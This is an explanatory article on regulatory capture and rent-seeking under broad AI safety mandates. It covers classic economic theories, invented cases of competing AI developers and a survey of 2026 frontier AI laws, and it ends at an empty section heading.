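# Regulatory capture and rent-seeking under broad AI safety mandates

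## What are regulatory capture, rent-seeking and a broad mandate?

Regulatory capture is the bending of public rules to serve a private interest instead of the public interest. Rent-seeking is spending money and effort to get income from government rules instead of from making something people want to buy. Economists and political scientists developed both ideas by studying railways, broadcasting, trucking and airlines. Legislators, companies and researchers now apply them to artificial intelligence, because some proposed laws would make an agency responsible for keeping AI safe and let it decide what "safe" means.

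In a hypothetical case, a statute forbids the release of any AI model that isn't "safe", and a new regulator has to decide whether safety requires a three-month test by outside experts before each release. Three developers are waiting for the decision. The leader, which has the most capable models, already sells its best one and won't have another ready for a year. A laggard, meaning a developer behind the leader, finished a model of the same quality last week. The third is a small company that makes open-weight models. It publishes their trained parameters, or weights (the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output), so anyone can download and run the models.

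If the regulator requires the test, the leader has no competition at the top of the market for another three months, which is worth, say, $400 million a month. The laggard loses a quarter's sales, and the small company, which can't pay for three months of expert testing, may give up on advanced models altogether. If the regulator accepts a week of in-house testing instead, the leader loses that $1.2 billion. All three companies therefore have a reason to hire lobbyists, even if they are all honest.

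Real proposals have come close to this. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September 2026 US Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models. Earlier that year Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, had spoken of releasing powerful models only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed in June set up a voluntary scheme instead, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) by the Washington think tank CSIS.

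### Rent and rent-seeking

The leader's $1.2 billion is a rent, meaning income above what a firm would earn under competition. Here, a government rule creates it. The leader earned its income before the laggard caught up by building a better model, but its income during the three months of testing comes from the rule. The two look identical in the company's accounts, so separating them requires an estimate of what the laggard would have sold, and people with money at stake will disagree about that estimate.

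The economists Gordon Tullock, in 1967, and Anne Krueger, in 1974, drew attention to a cost beyond the transfer itself, which is the money spent trying to win or prevent it. With $1.2 billion at stake, the leader could rationally spend a great deal to get the test adopted, and the laggard could spend a great deal to stop it. The money they pay lawyers and consultants for this makes no model better or safer. Rent-seeking can also take forms other than lobbying. Krueger examined a system in India that allotted import licences in proportion to each firm's production capacity, which gave firms a reason to build plant they didn't need for output so they could qualify for more licences.

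### When influence becomes capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study based on expert interviews, defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that contravenes the public interest and that industry brought about by influencing policymakers. Lobbying alone is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad rule that industry influence did not cause.

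The three-month test would be a case of capture if four weeks of testing could have found everything and the regulator chose three months because the leader persuaded or pressed it to. It wouldn't be capture if the leader lobbied hard for the test, but the regulator checked the claim and shorter tests really did miss dangerous abilities that a longer one finds. The leader would still collect its $1.2 billion, but the public would get a rule it needed. It also wouldn't be capture if nobody lobbied and the regulator misread the research and imposed a long test that finds nothing. The leader would gain just as much from this bad rule, but private influence wouldn't have produced it. Wei and colleagues add that some industry participation is desirable, since firms have technical knowledge that regulators lack.

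*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article that warns of capture in technology regulation, cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broader definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. That definition would include the useful lobbying described above, so one could no longer conclude from a finding of capture that something had gone wrong.

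Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly. Regulation is captured only if the industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns it away from the public interest. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry, and show deliberate industry action strong enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Evidence of who benefited is not enough. They cite the economist Roger Noll's observation that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to succeed. Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may miss real cases, but they accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common.

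In 1927, the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the American broadcast band. Later writers commonly attributed the decision to capture by established stations that wanted less room for competitors. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* (Moss and Carpenter, 2014) reports that David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found essentially no evidence of this. Listeners and equipment manufacturers had also supported the decision.

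The private interest can also come from outside the regulated industry. Carpenter and Moss allow that labour unions or activists could capture a rule. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists education, healthcare, financial services, lawyers and media companies among the entrenched groups whose economic interests AI may challenge. An established business in one of these groups, or an "outside incumbent", could want a strict AI rule for reasons that have little to do with safety.

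### Stricter rules, weaker rules

Capture can make rules stricter or weaker. Entry-barrier capture makes rules stricter in ways that keep out or burden competitors, as the needlessly long test does. Corrosive capture, Carpenter's term, weakens rules or their enforcement. In the invented case, it would occur if all three developers persuaded the regulator to accept a signed statement that a model is safe. They would mainly avoid a cost, whereas the leader's gain from the long test is a rent.

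George Stigler, the Chicago economist whose 1971 article shaped the modern theory of regulatory capture, had entry barriers in mind. Wei and colleagues note that most commentators on AI still use "capture" in this sense, in a debate where companies also accuse one another of it. That usage may be out of date, since Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to shrink regulation has probably become considerably more common than pressure to expand it as health, safety and environmental regulation has grown.

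Capture also varies in how much damage it does, and Moss and Carpenter express this as an inequality. Let B be the benefit of a regulation, K its cost, C the loss that capture adds, and η the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Capture is weak while

B − K − C ≥ η

and strong once the left side falls below η. Put invented figures on the testing rule: it prevents $10 billion of harm, costs $4 billion, and η is zero. If capture wastes another $2 billion, the public is still $4 billion better off with the rule than without it, and abolishing it would be a mistake. If capture wastes $7 billion, the public would do better to repeal the rule or replace it entirely. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture quite rare.

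### Three ways for a mandate to be broad

All of this assumes that somebody can define the public interest. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests checking whether policy advances the industry's interests instead of the aims of statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This method depends on how well the statute is written. If the statute's stated aim is to "keep AI safe", the leader and the laggard can both cite it to support the test they prefer, and an observer has little basis for judging the regulator's choice.

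A mandate is the task and the powers that a statute gives a regulator. It is broad when it lets the regulator decide which harms count, how safe is safe enough, or which safety measures to require. A mandate can be broad in one respect and narrow in another.

A mandate can be broad in the range of harms and industries it covers. California's frontier AI law, S.B. 53, concentrates on a short list of catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models adds large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, according to CSIS. Mandates also differ in which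 industries they cover. S.B. 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on auditors and operators of computing clusters as well as developers.

A mandate may also be broad because its standard is open to interpretation. An order to "drive safely" leaves a traffic officer far more to decide than a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. Similarly, terms such as "safe", "unacceptable risk" and "duty of care" leave more to judgment than a 15-day deadline for reporting an accident. Even a law that covers few harms can have an open standard. A law confined to biological weapons, for example, could require only an "acceptable" level of risk, and somebody would have to choose that level. Many of the frameworks that CSIS compared leave that choice to the developer, who sets its own risk tiers and discloses them.

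A broad mandate can also contain conflicting goals. A regulator told to protect the public, encourage innovation and keep domestic firms ahead of foreign ones has to rank the three, and it can defend nearly any ranking by pointing to the statute. The Minerals Management Service, now often cited as an example of capture, oversaw American offshore drilling at the time of the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010 and also collected revenue from mineral leases. Christopher Carrigan's study, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, found special-interest influence there, but also that voters and legislators had given the agency potentially incompatible aims. AI regulation could easily have the same problem, since the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 distinct goals for it, including harm prevention, fairness, innovation and competitiveness.

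### Two meanings of "outcome-focused"

"Outcome-focused" sounds like the opposite of broad. It isn't quite, and people use the phrase for two different things.

A mandate can set the agency a measurable goal, such as halving the number of serious AI-assisted cyberattacks within five years, and make it answer to the legislature for the result. An agency with that goal may still pursue it through prescriptive rules, which tell firms which methods, tests or equipment to use. The three-month test is a prescriptive rule, and the leader could lobby for it under this mandate as easily as under a vague one.

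The phrase can also describe a result that the law requires of firms. A statute might cap the share of attempts in which a released model gives working help with a nerve agent under a published test, and let each developer choose how to train or filter its model to meet the limit. In the strict sense, an outcome-focused mandate specifies the result and leaves the method to the firm. Such a mandate can still be broad. "Release only safe models" requires a result without prescribing a method, but the regulator again has to decide what "safe" means.

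### What the rules require in December 2026

Much of current AI safety law applies only to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators usually identify them with a compute threshold, which is based on the number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A failed Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act, now pending in Congress, use the same number, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The EU applies its heaviest duties from 10^25. Citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover about six times as many models.

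The main regimes require the following:

- California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, makes all frontier developers publish a transparency report before deploying a new model and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, as Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains, and it makes the large ones publish a safety framework as well.
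- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), requires developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger.
- Illinois's S.B. 315, which CSIS listed as recently approved in June 2026, imposes similar duties and makes evaluation by an outside party compulsory.
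- The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, and requires those above 10^25 FLOP, or whose models the EU's AI Office designates, to evaluate their models, reduce risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity.
- The White House accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is a voluntary commitment to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

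The California and New York laws mostly require developers to disclose how they manage risk. There was still no comprehensive federal statute as of 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The administration has tried to override state laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, according to *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, although a November outline from its co-sponsor Lori Trahan would let more protective state laws stand. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for frontier safety legislation,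 but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

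## Why would a regulator come to serve the firms it regulates?

Economists have several explanations for why a safety agency might favour the firms it regulates, even though it has a public mission and a public budget and most of its staff presumably want to do the job well. Some explanations concern the legislators who write the mandate and others concern the officials who carry it out, so a remedy can easily address the wrong group. For example, banning officials from taking jobs with AI companies would not remove a favour that the legislature wrote into the statute.

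### Few winners, many losers

The answer starts with an argument from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule adds $2 a year to what each of 100 million people pays for AI services, and the money is split evenly among four developers. Each developer gains $50 million a year and can easily justify hiring lawyers to defend the rule. A customer would spend more than $2 worth of her time finding out that the rule exists.

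The customers lose as much as the developers gain, and together they could afford as many lawyers. But each customer would get her $2 back whether or not she had contributed, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Olson concluded that large groups rarely organise around a shared interest alone. They need a way to compel membership, or a private benefit for those who join, such as the insurance a professional association offers its members. A small group can organise without either, because one member may gain enough to make paying for the whole campaign worthwhile.

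Frontier AI has few developers and each has a lot at stake, so on Olson's reasoning they should find it easy to organise. The people unsafe AI might harm should find it hard, since they number in the millions and each bears a tiny share of the risk. Yet AI safety groups do lobby, and philanthropists pay for many of them, which is one way to overcome this difficulty.

### What industries want from the state

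George Stigler applied this logic to regulation. According to ProMarket (2021), he took from Olson the conclusion that a compact group of producers will organise better than its customers. In his 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler described something like a market, in which industries demand regulation and political parties supply it. He claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though later writers identified the article with the idea.

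Stigler listed four things that an industry might want from government: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, rules that hold back substitute products or encourage complementary ones, and help with fixing prices. American oil refiners got import quotas rather than cash, which raised the country's bill for petroleum products by $5 billion a year or more. Stigler reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but every new refinery could have claimed a share of it. He hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

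Parties supply these favours because they need votes and resources. Citizens vote rarely, choose between bundles of policies and have little reason to study any single policy. A politician who turns away ten large industries can expect all ten to support her opponent, while most of the voters she protected won't notice.

Stigler tested the theory on a case that resembles the position of an outside incumbent in AI. Trucks began to take freight from the railways in the 1920s, and by the early 1930s every state limited truck weights. If the railways had influenced these limits, Stigler expected them to be tightest in states with short rail hauls, because trucks competed best over short distances. He also expected looser limits where many farmers had trucks and where the roads were good. All three patterns held for four-wheel trucks, and together they accounted for about half of the variation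 between states. For six-wheel trucks they accounted for only a quarter, and the link with road quality was too weak to rule out chance.

Texas and Louisiana provide more direct evidence. Both allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the railway. A heavy truck wears out the road just as fast in either case, so concern for the highways can't explain the difference.

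Stigler argues that even a powerful industry doesn't get everything it wants from regulation. Politicians consider the number of firms as well as their market shares, so small firms do better under regulation than they would in a private cartel. The oil programme gave the smallest refiners quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent. A revenue threshold like New York's, which spares AI developers earning less than $500 million, fits this pattern. But a legislature might also set such a threshold because it thinks large developers pose more risk, so the threshold alone is poor evidence for either explanation.

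### Politicians with interests of their own

Stigler's politicians mostly deliver what the industry will pay for. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, gave them a choice to make in an article of 1976. Let p be the regulated price, π(p) the industry's profit at that price, and M the politician's support, which falls when customers pay more and rises when the industry earns more. She gains most support at the price where

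−M_p = M_π × π′(p)

The left side is the support she loses among customers by raising the price slightly, and the right side is the support she gains from the industry. Profit peaks at the price a monopolist would charge, so π′(p) is zero there. The last small increase before that point gains her almost no support from the industry but still loses her support among customers, so she sets a lower price, and no group gets everything it wants.

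The length of an AI safety test could work the same way. In the invented case of the three developers, the leader wants the test to last a year, until its own next model is ready. Each extra month loses the politician support from the laggard and from waiting customers. She might settle on three months, and the leader might complain that this was too short, even though the rule still favoured it. This makes Peltzman's account more realistic than Stigler's, but also harder to refute, because almost any division of the gains is consistent with it.

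Politicians can also profit from rules they never adopt. In *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987), McChesney argued that they can threaten an industry with a costly rule and accept payment for dropping it, which he called rent extraction. Firms that pay protect their ordinary profits but gain no new privilege.

One of his examples is a used-car warranty rule that Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to start drafting in 1975 and then vetoed in 1982. Of the 251 legislators who supported the veto and ran again that year, 89 per cent received money from the car dealers' association, an average of more than $2,300 each. Only 22 per cent of the 125 who had opposed the veto received any, and they received about $1,000 each on average. Of the supporters the association funded, 66 had received nothing from it in 1980.

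These figures show dealers rewarding their allies, but not that Congress ordered the rule to collect from the dealers. A Congress that wanted to please consumers in 1975 and gave way to pressure in 1982 would have left the same record. McChesney's example of the brewers is more telling. In 1985 they paid members of the tax-writing committees $2,000 appearance fees when, according to a newspaper, nobody was seriously proposing a higher beer tax.

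### What the agency knows and the legislature doesn't

None of this explains how an agency could favour a firm against the wishes of the legislature that created it. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988; journal version 1991) models how this could happen. In the model, Congress wants what is best for society but has no time or expertise to study a monopoly firm, so it relies on an agency.

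The firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run, but Congress sees only the final cost. A firm with cheap technology can therefore claim that it is expensive, collect the higher payment and put in less effort. This gain is called an information rent.

When the agency investigates, it sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs. It can give the proof to Congress or claim that it found nothing, but it can't forge proof. If the proof shows that costs are low, disclosing it wipes out the firm's rent, so the firm will pay for silence. Outright bribes are uncommon, but Laffont and Tirole list other means: a future job, personal friendship, holding back public criticism of the agency, and help from elected officials whose campaigns the industry funds. All of these waste some of the value transferred, so a dollar that the firm spends might be worth only 30 cents to the official.

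Congress foresees this and tries to make honesty pay better. Let G be the firm's gain from concealment, k the share of each dollar that reaches officials in a form they value, and R what they gain by reporting the proof. Reporting is the better choice for them when

R ≥ k × G

(Laffont and Tirole write k as 1/(1 + λ), where λ measures how wasteful the transfer is.)

Suppose an AI agency finds a dangerous ability in a new model, and hiding the finding would be worth $100 million to the developer. If 30 cents of each dollar the developer spends reaches officials as jobs or favours, it can offer them up to $30 million. For officials to report the finding anyway, they must gain at least $30 million from doing so. No government pays its inspectors that much, though promotion, professional pride and a bigger budget also count toward the total.

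The alternatives are to reduce k or G. Limits on later employment in the industry reduce k, but Laffont and Tirole cite the objection that such limits are harmful when few people have the expertise. They conclude that the main response to capture is to reduce the stake, G. In their model, Congress reimburses a firm that claims high costs closer to its actual costs, so a low-cost firm gains less by making that claim. However, firms then have less reason to economise. In the AI case, the law could let the developer keep selling to a few vetted customers while it fixes the problem. If that cut its gain from hiding the finding to $20 million, the agency would need to gain only $6 million from reporting. The limited sales would expose the public to some extra risk.

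In Laffont and Tirole's model, no one pays a bribe because Congress has already adjusted its rules to prevent it. Possible capture still does harm by making the rules blunter, which they compare to the hidden part of an iceberg. A record without scandals is therefore weak evidence that capture does no harm.

They also found that opposing lobbies don't always cancel each other out. They added environmentalists, who want lower output because it means less pollution. When Congress is unsure about the firm's costs, it settles for lower output, so the environmentalists too can gain from an agency that conceals what it knows. To reduce that gain, Congress allows more output when it lacks proof of the firm's costs, which also raises what a low-cost firm can earn by hiding them. A stronger environmental lobby therefore makes the firm richer. This result depends on the firm having to keep operating,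 and it may reverse if Congress can shut the firm down.

The model's other assumptions include a public-spirited Congress and secret bargains that both sides keep. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) replaces the single encounter with a series, in which a firm deals with a succession of short-serving agency experts who may again hide what they find. The assumption that nobody can forge evidence suits cost records better than tests of AI models. Test results are often open to interpretation, and an official could help a developer merely by reading an ambiguous one generously.

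### How much would firms spend?

In 1980 Gordon Tullock proposed a way to calculate what rivals would spend on winning a favour. His contest works like a raffle in which a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the tickets. If firm i spends xᵢ, all firms together spend X, and the prize is V, firm i can expect to make

V × xᵢ/X − xᵢ

It keeps spending until another dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V(X − xᵢ)/X² = 1. With n equal firms, X is n times what each spends, and the equation gives

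- spending by each firm: V(n − 1)/n²
- spending by all firms: V(n − 1)/n

If five firms compete for a $10 billion prize, each spends $1.6 billion, for a total of $8 billion. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, worth $2 billion on average, so its expected profit is $400 million. A firm that raised its spending to $2.6 billion would increase its chance to 29 per cent, but its expected profit would fall to about $290 million. If it cut its spending to $600 million, its expected profit would fall to about $260 million. No firm can do better by changing its spending alone, even though all five would be better off if each spent half as much.

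Tullock's result assumes one prize of known size, a single winner, and identical, risk-neutral firms that choose their spending at the same time. It also assumes that influence depends only on money, not on the merits of a proposal.

Real spending is far smaller. Registered lobbying of the US federal government costs a few billion dollars a year across all industries, while a single rule can be worth that much. Economists call this gap Tullock's puzzle. Differences in how much firms value a rule explain some of it. If a rule is worth $10 billion to one firm and $2 billion to its only rival, the same model gives total spending of about $1.7 billion, against $5 billion if both valued it at $10 billion, because the firm with less to gain sees little point in competing hard. Firms that would share a favour may also leave the lobbying to one another, as Olson's customers do. Stigler also expected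 the price of political help to be low, because a party that demanded too much from industries would risk losing office to one that demanded less.

Some of the spending may also not be recorded as lobbying, because it goes to research grants, legal work or factories that a firm builds only to qualify for a licence. Or governments may have less to sell than the theory implies. The political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued in 2003 that most American campaign contributions are better understood as a way for people to take part in politics than as payment for policies. Tullock's formula is therefore a poor forecast of any company's lobbying bill, and a small bill doesn't prove that little was at stake.

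### Allies, information and outlook

Firms can spend less when another group argues for the rules they want. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the FTC, described this kind of coalition in 1983 using the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day each week. Without the two groups ever having to meet, the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers had money to reward those who did.

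A long AI safety test could attract the same kind of support. Safety researchers might want it because some dangerous abilities take months to find, and the leader might want it because it holds back the laggard. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs", where a firm gains from a rule because it burdens competitors more. The leader's motive doesn't make the researchers wrong. But Yandle's account is a reason to look at a rule's details, since the public-spirited supporters may care only that a test exists, while the leader cares who must take it and how long it lasts.

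Influence can also work on officials who want nothing from the industry. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for the control firms gain by supplying information. A regulator who depends on developers for data about their models will tend to see the problems the developers chose to measure. Firms can also gain influence by submitting so many technical comments that the agency's staff spend their time answering them and public-interest groups with two or three experts can't keep up.

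James Kwak, another legal scholar, described "cultural capture" in a study of financial regulators before the 2008 crisis. He argued that officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, as higher in status, or as part of their social circle. An official who regulates AI and trained alongside a developer's engineers may trust their judgment on a hard question without expecting any reward. Laffont and Tirole's remedy wouldn't help here, because she isn't hiding anything. She may also agree with the engineers because they are right, which makes cultural capture hard to study.

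### How strong is the case for capture?

Three years after Stigler's article, the law professor Richard Posner (1974) wrote in *Theories of Economic Regulation* that he thought the economists' version of capture theory the most promising one available, but he found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it. He pointed out that the consumer-protection laws of those years did not obviously result from interest-group pressure. Stigler's own evidence was uneven. He tried to predict how early states would license 11 occupations from each occupation's size and its concentration in cities, but more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he called the results "not robust". A contributor to ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the core weaknesses of Stigler's article.

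The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained in 1980 why the theory might fit some laws well and others badly. He sorted regulation by whether people expect its benefits and its costs to each fall on a small group or on the public.

| Type of politics | Who gains | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | A small group | The public | Licences that protect a profession |
| Entrepreneurial | The public | A small group | The US car safety law of 1966 |
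| Interest-group | A small group | Another small group | Labour laws that set unions against employers |
| Majoritarian | The public | The public | Social Security |

Olson and Stigler's reasoning fits client politics best. It explains car safety regulation much less well, because the carmakers were few, rich and well organised, yet Congress regulated them after Ralph Nader and others had made the issue popular. Wilson called such politics entrepreneurial because somebody has to mobilise a public that wouldn't organise on its own. A law that makes a few AI developers pay for tests that protect everybody belongs to the same type. If the tests also shift sales from a lagging developer to a leading one, the law also involves interest-group politics, and a public-minded campaign for it may gain an ally with other motives.

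A worthwhile rule can also favour large firms. Peltzman accepted this in his later work, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). The US requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and large established firms can afford to do so more easily than small innovators can.

An advantage to large firms therefore does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, which also requires evidence that policy shifted away from the public interest and that industry deliberately worked to cause the shift. To meet that standard for the three-month test, an accuser would need an independent estimate of how long testing has to take, and drafts or memos showing that the regulator had been planning a four-week test and changed course after the leader intervened.

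She would then have to rule out innocent explanations. A strong one is that the public blames officials far more for letting a disaster through than for delaying a useful product, so a nervous regulator might choose three months without hearing from any lobbyist. Carpenter made a related point about drug approval in 2004, using a model of a regulator that nobody has captured. In the model, patients press hardest for the first treatment for a disease, so the regulator approves early entrants faster than later ones, even when the later drugs are better. A historian who had only the approval dates would see that established firms repeatedly got faster approval than their challengers, and might well attribute this to lobbying.

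## How can a safety rule hurt one firm more than its rivals?

A firm that lobbies for a safety rule usually has to obey it too, so it must expect to earn more from the rule than it pays to comply. Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* how that can happen in a market with one dominant firm and many small competitors. If the small firms' costs rise, they sell less, and the dominant firm can charge more or take some of their customers. Its profit rises if the price it can charge for the same quantity increases by more than its own average cost per unit.

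They compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a large firm cuts its prices to drive smaller ones out. The large firm loses money faster than its victims because it sells more, and it can only hope to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs is profitable immediately, even if every rival stays in business. A mandatory product standard may also shut rivals out at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

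How far the price rises depends on the customers and the rivals. Let ΔMC be the increase in the rivals' cost of serving one more customer, ΔAC the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and σ its market share. Let ε measure how sharply customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and εₛ how sharply rivals expand their sales. The dominant firm gains when

ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ)) > ΔAC

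Suppose a rule makes developers screen every conversation for dangerous requests, and this adds $10 a year per customer to the smaller developers' costs. The leader has 60 per cent of the market, and εₛ is 2. If ε is 0.8, the left side is $5, so the leader gains if it can screen for less than $5 a year per customer. If customers are quicker to leave and ε is 2.4, the left side falls to $2.50.

Oster (1982), in *The Strategic Use of Regulatory Investment by Industry Sub-Groups*, had already linked this kind of strategy to regulation. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, built on her work and argued that the calculation is the same whether a firm raises its rivals' costs itself or gets the government to do it. In their account, firms in the same industry can value the same rule very differently, so some will pay to get it and others will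 pay to block it, whereas Stigler had mostly treated an industry as a single buyer of regulation.

### Fixed costs and newcomers

Some safety duties cost about the same whatever the size of the company. A compliance programme that costs $50 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, and 25 per cent at one that earns $200 million. If both charge $200 a year per customer, the programme costs the large company 20 cents per customer and the small one $50.

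The large company doesn't automatically gain from this. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that earlier theory concentrated on variable costs, which rise with each extra sale. A fixed cost doesn't change what the small company spends to serve one more customer, so it has little reason to raise its price while it stays in business. The large company gains if the small one closes, gives up on advanced models or never enters the market. A price rise of 1 per cent would then bring the large company $500 million a year, ten times what it spends on compliance, if its customers stayed.

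Fixed costs favour large AI companies even without regulation. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, observe that a general-purpose model costs a great deal to train and very little to run, so the average cost falls as the number of users grows. They conclude that the market for the most capable models tends toward monopoly. A compliance programme adds another fixed cost, and it would be hard to tell afterwards whether training costs or compliance costs had kept a particular newcomer out.

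Newcomers are also easier to beat politically. Suppose a rule would shut a competitor out of sales worth $500 million after running costs. A company that has already spent $300 million training its model can't get that money back, so it would spend up to the full $500 million to stop the rule. A company that hasn't yet spent the $300 million would spend at most $200 million, the profit it hoped to make. The leader benefits equally from excluding either one, which is why Salop and colleagues call blocking new entry the "better buy". The think tank R Street Institute says that entrepreneurs who haven't yet entered the AI market aren't organised and have little voice in politics.

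### What a leader could want

Requiring a licence to develop advanced models would suit a market leader because new firms would have to comply before they could enter the market. If approval takes a year and a start-up spends $10 million a month on staff and computing, the start-up needs another $120 million before it can sell anything. A leader with products already on sale can pay for its application out of revenue.

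A rule costs an established firm least when it applies only to things built after it takes effect. *The Strategic Abuse of the Antitrust Laws* (McAfee and Vakkur, 2004) describes a company that controlled more than 95 per cent of billboard advertising in Columbia, South Carolina, and lobbied the city to restrict the market's growth. The company already had plenty of billboards, while its challenger, Omni Outdoor Advertising, needed new ones. Omni sued under antitrust law and lost.

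A rule can also become an entry barrier years after its adoption. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that a threshold fixed at today's frontier will cover a much broader range of models as the technology advances, including models from small firms that may be unable to comply. Ball expects the cost of a given AI capability to fall by about a factor of ten within a year. At that rate, a rule written for models that cost $1 billion to develop would reach developers spending $10 million two years later. A leading firm could therefore accept a duty that at first applies only to large companies, expecting it to apply later to much smaller challengers.

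Limits on open-weight models could help a leading firm even more, because open-weight developers can't comply simply by spending more. If a rule requires every developer to monitor how people use its models, a company that runs its model on its own servers can do so. Ball notes that monitoring is often infeasible for open-weight developers, and that they can't guarantee some other safeguards because anyone with the weights can remove them. The monitoring rule would then work as a ban on open-weight models. There is also a real safety argument for such a ban, since a safeguard that a criminal can remove offers little protection. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change.

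### What a laggard could want

In the invented case of the three developers, the leader wanted a three-month test because its best model was already on sale and the laggard's was still awaiting release. Six months later, the leader's next model might be ready while the laggard was still developing its own, and the laggard would then ask for the test.

Suppose the two firms improve their models at the same steady pace, with the laggard four months behind the leader. A rule requires firms to wait three months before releasing any model above a fixed level of capability. Capability is measured in months of progress, with that level set at 0.

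| Months after the leader reaches level 0 | Leader's best released product | Laggard's best released product | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

For the first three months, the leader can't release anything better, while the laggard is still below the level and keeps improving its products. The gap falls to one month just before the leader releases its first delayed model. It widens again once the laggard's models have to wait too, and is back to four months by month 7. If each month of the gap costs the laggard $20 million a month in sales, the rule saves the laggard $240 million over those seven months and nothing afterwards.

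A rule that binds only the leading firm would be worth more to the laggard. The leader's products would always come out three months late and the laggard's on time, so the gap would stay at one month. That would save the laggard $60 million a month for as long as the rule lasted. Legislators could produce this effect without naming the leader. If they exempted any model no more capable than one already on sale, everything the laggard made would qualify. They might have a good reason to do so, because a new model adds little danger if people can already buy something equally capable.

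In both versions the leader stays four months ahead in its own laboratory. A cap on capability would eliminate that lead, because the leader would have to stop at the cap and the laggard would reach it four months later. A pause on all training might not help the laggard. If both firms have to stop on the same day, the gap stays at four months, and the leader can keep selling the better product until the pause ends. The laggard gains if the pause applies only above a capability level that the leader has reached and the laggard hasn't.

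A laggard could also ask for rules that make the leader share its model or its safety methods. Vipra and Korinek suggest that governments may need to regulate the producers of the most advanced models somewhat like public utilities, with disclosure and equal access rights. Their aim is to protect users from a monopoly. But a laggard that could build products on the leader's model, or read how the leader made it safe, would spend less to catch up.

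### The parallel with antitrust law

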